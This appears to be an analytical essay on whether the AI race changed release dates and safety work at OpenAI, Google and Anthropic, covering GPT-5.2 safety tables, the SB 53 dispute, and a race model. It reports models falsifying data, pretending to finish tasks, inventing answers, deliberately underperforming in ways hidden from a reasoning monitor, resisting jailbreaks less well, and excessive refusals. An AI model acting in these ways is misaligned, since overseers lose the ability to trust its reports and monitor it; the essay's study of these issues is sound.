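The same release made ChatGPT less cautious. GPT-5.2 Instant had declined to help calculate how to hit a real target with an arrow at long range, while GPT-5.3 Instant offered to build a detailed model of the shot. That fits the memo's reported goal of fewer refusals. Whether this is a loss depends on how many of the old refusals prevented harm, and for archery probably very few did.

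GPT-4o's retirement fits the critics' fear less well. OpenAI had tried to remove the model when it launched GPT-5 in August 2025, but brought it back for paying users after protests. According to OpenAI (2026), only 0.1% of users still chose it each day by January. Quiroz-Gutierrez puts this at about 100,000 people, assuming 100 million daily users. The true number was probably higher, since ChatGPT had more than 800 million users a week. OpenAI retired the model during a campaign to increase ChatGPT's use, even though these people were very attached to it.

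The sacrifice was small, though, because it affected so few people. OpenAI also said that feedback about GPT-4o's warmth had shaped GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, which let users choose a "Friendly" style and adjust the model's warmth and enthusiasm. Making warmth optional is safer than giving everyone an overly agreeable chatbot, but the people most likely to choose it may include those most at risk.

OpenAI's results on LMArena were mixed. In December, GPT-5.2 on its high reasoning setting ranked 17th, well below GPT-5.1 in 8th, according to Aigazine's *GPT-5.2 Hits 14th Place in No-Reasoning Tests While GPT-5.1-high Leads Reasoning Category*. The February update to GPT-5.2 Instant gained 40 points over the earlier version and reached fifth place with 1478, as Altman announced and Aigazine's *OpenAI's GPT-5.2-chat-latest Climbs to Arena Top 5 with 1478 Score* reported.

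By the formula above, a 40-point gain means voters would prefer the new version about 56 times in 100. The score was based on about 2,300 votes, so it could easily have been 10 points too high or too low. But OpenAI had said this update made the model's tone more measured. If so, voters do not always reward flattery, and a lab can improve its ranking without it.

OpenAI did not gain a lasting lead. On 22 November 2026 it had no model in the top 15 on Arena (2026), although its GPT-6 Astra had been listed since September. GPT-5.2 on its high setting was 108th, seven places below a version of GPT-4o from 26 March 2025. That version was apparently GG, which Altman had called too sycophantic. The two models may be only a few points apart, but voters liked GPT-5.2 no better even though it was newer and built for much harder work.

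## Whether the race changed release dates and safety work

The Wall Street Journal reported that executives overruled some OpenAI employees who wanted more time to improve GPT-5.2 before its release on 11 December. Fidji Simo told reporters at the launch that the code red had helped with the model but was "not the reason it is coming out this week in particular" (Kahn, 2025, *OpenAI aims to silence concerns it is falling behind*). Both accounts can be true, because OpenAI could have spent many months building the model and still released it sooner than some of its staff wanted.

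### The timing of GPT-5.2

The evidence supports Simo's claim that OpenAI had been working on GPT-5.2 for many months. Companies such as Notion, Box and Shopify had tested it for several weeks. Kahn points out that this would mean the model was complete before the code red. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *GPT-5.2 Is Frontier Only For The Frontier* that one reviewer, Matt Shumer, had access from 25 November. That was a week after Google released Gemini 3, which was too little time for OpenAI to build a new model.

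The choice of date is less clear. Max Schwarzer, who led the team responsible for the later stages of training, said that OpenAI had "talked about" this specific week many months earlier, VentureBeat reported, but he did not say when the company settled on it. Altman promised in his memo that the model would come out the following week, so executives had probably chosen the date by 1 December. If Gemini 3 changed the date, it most likely did so before the code red.

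Perhaps OpenAI had long planned to release the model in mid-December, and executives refused when some staff asked to postpone it. In that case, pressure from Google did not bring the release forward, but it may have made OpenAI less willing to delay it. The executives might also have refused without that pressure. Mowshowitz adds that the Journal's report could describe a reckless push, or just three employees out of 25 who wanted more time.

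The request was reportedly about quality, not safety. Users' complaints after the launch were also mostly about quality. Many found GPT-5.2 slow and cold, and one said the most expensive version worked on some slides for nearly an hour before failing. OpenAI reportedly already planned another release in January to improve speed and personality. Still, a few more weeks would also have given the company time to fix safety problems, and its own tests had found at least one.

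### What the safety tests found

None of the published accounts of the memo names a safety team among the paused projects. This is weak evidence that safety work was unaffected, because a team can lose staff or computing power to a more urgent project without formally stopping work. One delay does suggest that safety concerns still influenced release dates. OpenAI had promised an "adult mode" for December 2025 but moved it to early 2026 because it was still working on telling teenagers from adults, according to Axios' *OpenAI updates ChatGPT after "Code Red" scramble*.

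Simo told reporters that GPT-5.2 improved on "pretty much every dimension of safety". OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports the results of the model's safety tests. The table gives the percentage of answers that avoided content OpenAI prohibits. Instant is the faster version, meant for everyday questions, and Thinking reasons before it answers.

| Type of test | Instant, old (5.1) | Instant, new (5.2) | Thinking, old (5.1) | Thinking, new (5.2) |
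|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mental health | 88.3 | 99.5 | 68.4 | 91.5 |
| Emotional reliance | 94.5 | 93.8 | 78.5 | 95.5 |
| Self-harm | 92.5 | 93.8 | 93.7 | 96.3 |
| Hate | 89.7 | 80.2 | 82.4 | 92.3 |
| Harassment | 83.6 | 77.0 | 74.9 | 85.9 |
| Illicit activity | 85.3 | 82.7 | 85.6 | 95.3 |
| Jailbreaks | 97.6 | 87.8 | 95.9 | 97.5 |

OpenAI built most of these tests from conversations that earlier models had handled badly, so the failure rates are much higher than in normal use. Simo's claim holds for Thinking, which did at least as well as its predecessor in all 11 content categories that OpenAI tested. Instant did worse than its predecessor in five. Some of those declines, such as the one for emotional reliance, are small enough to be noise.

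GPT-5.2 Instant's failure rate on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals, was 12.2%, up from 2.4%. OpenAI attributed some of the increase to its automated grader, but said the rest appeared to be a real decline in how the model handled some illicit requests, which it would investigate for future updates. OpenAI thus released the model with a known weakness that more time might have fixed. Even so, the model resisted jailbreaks slightly better than the October version of GPT-5 Instant.

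OpenAI also tested Thinking for deception, meaning answers that misrepresent the model's reasoning or what it has done. In real ChatGPT traffic, the rate fell from 7.7% for GPT-5.1 to 1.6% for GPT-5.2, but it rose in some artificial tests. When OpenAI asked questions about images it had removed and required a strict format, such as a single integer, GPT-5.2 invented an answer 88.8% of the time, compared with 34.3% for GPT-5.1. OpenAI said this was partly because the model was obeying the format. But the rate also rose with looser formats, from 34.1% to 54%, so the strict format cannot be the whole explanation. Mowshowitz suspected that OpenAI had concentrated on common tasks while the underlying tendency to deceive got slightly worse.

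OpenAI followed much the same procedure for the most dangerous capabilities as it had with earlier models. It treated GPT-5.2 as "High" risk in biology and chemistry, with the corresponding safeguards, and judged it below that level in hacking and AI research. Two outside organizations also tested the model. Irregular measured its hacking skills, and Apollo Research looked for scheming, in which a model secretly works against its developers. Apollo found that the model sometimes falsified data or pretended to have finished a task, but rarely tried to subvert its developers covertly. Apollo concluded that the model was unlikely to be capable of causing a catastrophe by scheming.

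In April 2026 OpenAI added results on whether a monitor that reads the model's written reasoning can detect bad behavior. GPT-5.2 was somewhat harder to monitor than GPT-5, partly because it sometimes underperformed deliberately without revealing this in its reasoning. These results came more than four months after the release, but haste probably did not cause the delay, since the paper describing the tests dates from December 2025.

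Reviewers were fairly unconcerned about GPT-5.2 itself. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, ranked it among the best models at avoiding sycophancy. Mowshowitz saw no sign of recklessness, but doubted that OpenAI could give each model proper attention if it released one every month. GPT-5.2 came out less than a month after GPT-5.1. OpenAI had anticipated this problem in April 2025, when it said it was building automated tests to keep up with more frequent releases. Such tests can find problems quickly, but the jailbreak result suggests that fixing those problems may take longer than the schedule allows.

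### The allegation about GPT-5.3-Codex

In early February 2026, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken California's new AI safety law, SB 53, by releasing the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards it had promised. The law requires large AI companies to publish plans for preventing catastrophes and then follow them. Simo told Heath that the code red was still on at the time of the allegation.

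OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets out the safeguards a model needs once it reaches certain levels of dangerous capability. GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model that OpenAI treated as High risk in cybersecurity. The Midas Project argued that this rating required extra safeguards against the model itself misbehaving, for example by deceiving people or sabotaging safety research, and that OpenAI did not appear to have put them in place (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*).

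OpenAI replied that it needed those safeguards only if a model also had "long-range autonomy", the ability to work independently for long periods, and that this model lacked it. The company said the framework's wording was ambiguous and that it had clarified it in the model's system card. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an AI policy group, said the wording did not look ambiguous to him.

The April 2025 forum post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* supports the critics. It described cybersecurity as the only category in the framework that triggered safeguards against misalignment. The post was written ten months before the dispute, so its author had no stake in it.

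OpenAI's defense is also hard to check. The company has no definitive test for long-range autonomy and relied on indirect tests and its own experts' judgment. OpenAI says in its *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card* (2026) that the model can take on "long-running tasks". This does not necessarily contradict the defense, because a person can steer the model while it works, but it shows how much the defense depends on what OpenAI counts as long-range autonomy.

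California's Attorney General would neither confirm nor deny an investigation, so the legal question remained open. It is also uncertain whether competition played a part. OpenAI had a reason to hurry because it was trying to regain its lead in coding, but there is no evidence that it left out the safeguards to save time. At the least, it could have clarified its rules before releasing a model that raised doubts about what they required.

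### OpenAI's clause on rivals' safeguards

The Preparedness Framework has referred openly to competition since April 2025. In OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company wrote that it "may adjust" its requirements if another frontier lab releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It set four conditions:

- OpenAI must first confirm that the risks in the outside world have really changed.
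- It must say publicly that it is making an adjustment.
- It must judge that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
- It must still keep its safeguards "at a level more protective", presumably than the rival's.

Fortune (2025) reported that critics of the clause included Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, which works on threats from advanced AI. A reasonable argument for the clause is that restricting a dangerous capability in one more product may protect nobody if the capability is already freely available elsewhere. However, OpenAI would judge whether its own conditions were met, while losing customers to the rival in question. If several labs adopted the same rule, each could also use another's decision to justify its own.

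OpenAI does not seem to have used the clause during the code red. It did not make the public announcement that the second condition requires, and it described its safeguards for GPT-5.2 as largely unchanged. The clause covers only severe risks, so it would not apply to a decision to make ChatGPT friendlier or less likely to refuse requests.

### Google's code red of 2022

Google's response to ChatGPT is an earlier case in which one company's release may have changed another's standards. Google's managers declared a code red in December 2022. According to Goldman, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said in autumn 2025 that Google had its own chatbot when ChatGPT was released but had not brought it to a level where "people would've been okay with Google putting out that product". He thought Google would have launched one perhaps a few months later if ChatGPT had not come out first.

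Google opened its chatbot, Bard, to the public in March 2023, less than four months after ChatGPT appeared. That is close to the delay Pichai described, so his remark is weak evidence that Google launched early. The obvious faults in its products are better evidence. Google apologized for historically inaccurate images from Gemini, and its AI search summaries became notorious for telling people to eat glue.

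Pichai's standard also depended partly on what the public would accept from Google. Millions of people used ChatGPT despite its mistakes. After that, Google could release a flawed chatbot with less risk to its reputation, even if the chatbot was no safer than before.

### A model of the race

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, worked out mathematically how competition could reduce safety. In their model, several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability *c* and chooses a level of safety *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is

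score = c − s

The team with the highest score wins. Its AI is then safe with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

Suppose the leader has a capability of 0.6 and the laggard 0.5. If the laggard chooses a safety level of 0.9, its score is 0.5 − 0.9 = −0.4. The leader can beat that with any safety level below 1.0, so it can be almost perfectly safe. If the laggard cuts its safety to 0.5, its score rises to 0, and the leader must lower its safety below 0.6 to stay ahead. The leader still wins, but the probability of disaster rises from almost nothing to more than 40%.

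How far this goes depends on how much the teams mind losing to each other, which the model calls enmity, *e*. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*. Suppose the teams know each other's capabilities and the leader is ahead by Δ. To overtake a leader with safety *s*, the laggard must cut its own safety to just below *s* − Δ, so winning is worth about *s* − Δ to it. Letting the leader win is worth *s*(1 − *e*). The laggard stops competing when these are equal, which happens at

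s = Δ / e

A larger lead (Δ) or less enmity (*e*) makes the outcome safer. If Δ is larger than *e*, the leader can be completely safe. With a lead of 0.1 and the maximum enmity of 1, however, the leader's safety is only 0.1, and the probability of disaster is 90%.

Armstrong and colleagues also found that information about teams' capabilities can increase the risk of disaster. For two teams with maximum enmity, and capabilities drawn at random between 0 and 1, the risk is 1/2 if neither team knows its own or its rival's capability, and 2/3 if both teams know both. Leaderboards such as LMArena give AI labs some of this information every day. But secrecy also makes it harder for rivals to trust each other enough to agree on a slower pace.

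The code red fits the model only partly. The model's teams can gain ground only by cutting safety, whereas Altman reportedly took people from advertising and other possible sources of revenue, which is more like raising *c* than lowering *s*. This could still have made OpenAI's rivals less careful, even if OpenAI stayed as careful as before. If the laggard in the example raised its capability from 0.5 to 0.65 and kept its safety at 0.9, the other team would need a safety level below 0.85 to win.

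The model also assumes a single race with one winner, but chatbot companies compete continually. A company that releases a bad product can lose users or face lawsuits, which gives it some reason to be careful. The percentages illustrate how the pressure works and are not estimates of real risk.

### The slowdowns of 2026

Two labs voluntarily slowed down in 2026 despite the competition. In August OpenAI announced that it had paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks, and that its largest planned run was still on hold. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explains that the growing risks from more capable models called for stronger safeguards during training. The large run restarted on 28 August, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), although some smaller runs remained on hold.

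Fortune (2026) reported that this was the first time OpenAI had paused any of its AI development over safety concerns. The Preparedness Framework had committed the company to stopping development at the highest level of cyber risk, so the pause was not entirely voluntary. But OpenAI kept that commitment even though it was costly, which counts against the view that its safety rules always give way to competition.

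In September Altman told all staff that OpenAI might slow its most advanced systems and wanted other companies to do the same, according to Valbuena Larrota (2026), in *OpenAI estudia frenar sus sistemas de inteligencia artificial más avanzados*, which cites Bloomberg. OpenAI had also asked California in August to strengthen SB 53, a law it had lobbied against the year before. One expert told Fortune (2026) that tougher rules might help OpenAI keep its lead by hindering competitors. That may be part of the motive, but a company that sincerely wanted to slow down would also want the same rules for its rivals.

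Anthropic went further in November, when its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. He said that no incident had prompted the delay. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him calling six weeks "very substantial" in a race where leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic was well placed to afford the delay, having just raised $81 billion in the largest initial public offering on record, according to *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026).

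The effect on AI progress as a whole is probably small. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, modeled the delay as postponing dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days (Lifland 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*). Anthropic's smaller-scale research continues in the meantime, and its competitors can keep training. The group considers Amodei's essay a step in the right direction but not far enough. It argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. The US lead over China is much shorter than that, so the group wants an international agreement.

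This matches the race model, in which a leader can be only as cautious as its lead allows. A company a few months ahead can give up six weeks, but not several years. Amodei rejects a complete pause as "infeasible and undesirable", partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. Ortutay reports that he instead wants regulation to block the training or release of models above certain capability thresholds unless their safety and security have improved too. Such a rule would also apply to Anthropic's American competitors, so Anthropic would lose less of its lead by slowing down.
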